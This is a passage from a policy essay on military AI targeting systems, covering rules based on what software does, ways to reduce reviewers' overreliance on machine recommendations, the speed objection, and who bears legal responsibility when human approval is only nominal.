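*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes regulating software by what it does, with stricter oversight for systems that help decide on or advise on lethal force, whether or not a person supervises them. This would prevent a military from avoiding scrutiny by adding an approval button. Wood and colleagues object to rules for "military AI" in general, because a translation program and a program that nominates targets fail in different ways. Their objection is a good reason to write separate tests for each type of system, but it does not justify leaving target nomination out of the rules.

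Another option, suggested by Holbrook and colleagues, is to make reviewers think before they see the AI's recommendation, or to show it only on request. Similar measures reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals, though that task is very different from targeting. Some fingerprint examiners have proposed hiding the computer's scores and shuffling its list of possible matches. But a reviewer who sees less of the software's output may miss correct warnings, such as an alert that a child has entered the street. A military could hide the score for a suspected fighter but show warnings about civilians immediately.

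Training is cheaper and the cadets' results support it, but it cannot fix a rule that officers should trust the software. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, offers draft procedures that units could adopt until official doctrine is updated. Such procedures can help an officer who wants to slow down, but units will not follow them for long if headquarters keeps demanding more targets.

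The general objection to all these measures is that they take time. An army that takes 20 minutes over each target may lose to one that takes 20 seconds, especially when missiles are in the air. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may already move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The objection is strong when a ship is under attack but weak when the target is a man asleep at home or a building that has been on a list for ten years, and a sensible rule would treat those cases differently.

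### Responsibility when approval is nominal

The analyst who approves the machine's result is the easiest person to blame, but may have had the least control. An analyst who ignores contrary evidence, or approves without looking when there was time to look, can fairly be held responsible. Blaming the analyst is much harder to justify if a commander allowed only 20 seconds, withheld the underlying intelligence and ordered the analyst to accept the result. Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, but an order to approve a single plausible name on a screen rarely looks clearly unlawful.

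The commander who set those conditions had more control than the reviewers and usually knew more. Kahn and colleagues likewise blame senior leaders' decisions when standing procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. They doubt the reports that Lavender's reviewers had only seconds to check each target, and attribute Israel's use of the system to the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

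Holding commanders criminally liable is difficult. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. If the analyst made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. A prosecutor would have a better case based on the commander's own conduct, because the duty to verify targets also applies to those who plan an attack. Someone who knowingly designs a check that cannot find errors can less plausibly claim an honest mistake than the analyst who uses it. The prosecutor would still have to prove the intent or recklessness that the particular crime requires.

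A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and can owe compensation even if no court convicts anyone. Victims' families can rarely force it to pay. They would need records of what the software recommended, what the reviewer saw and how long the review took, and the military holds any such records that exist.
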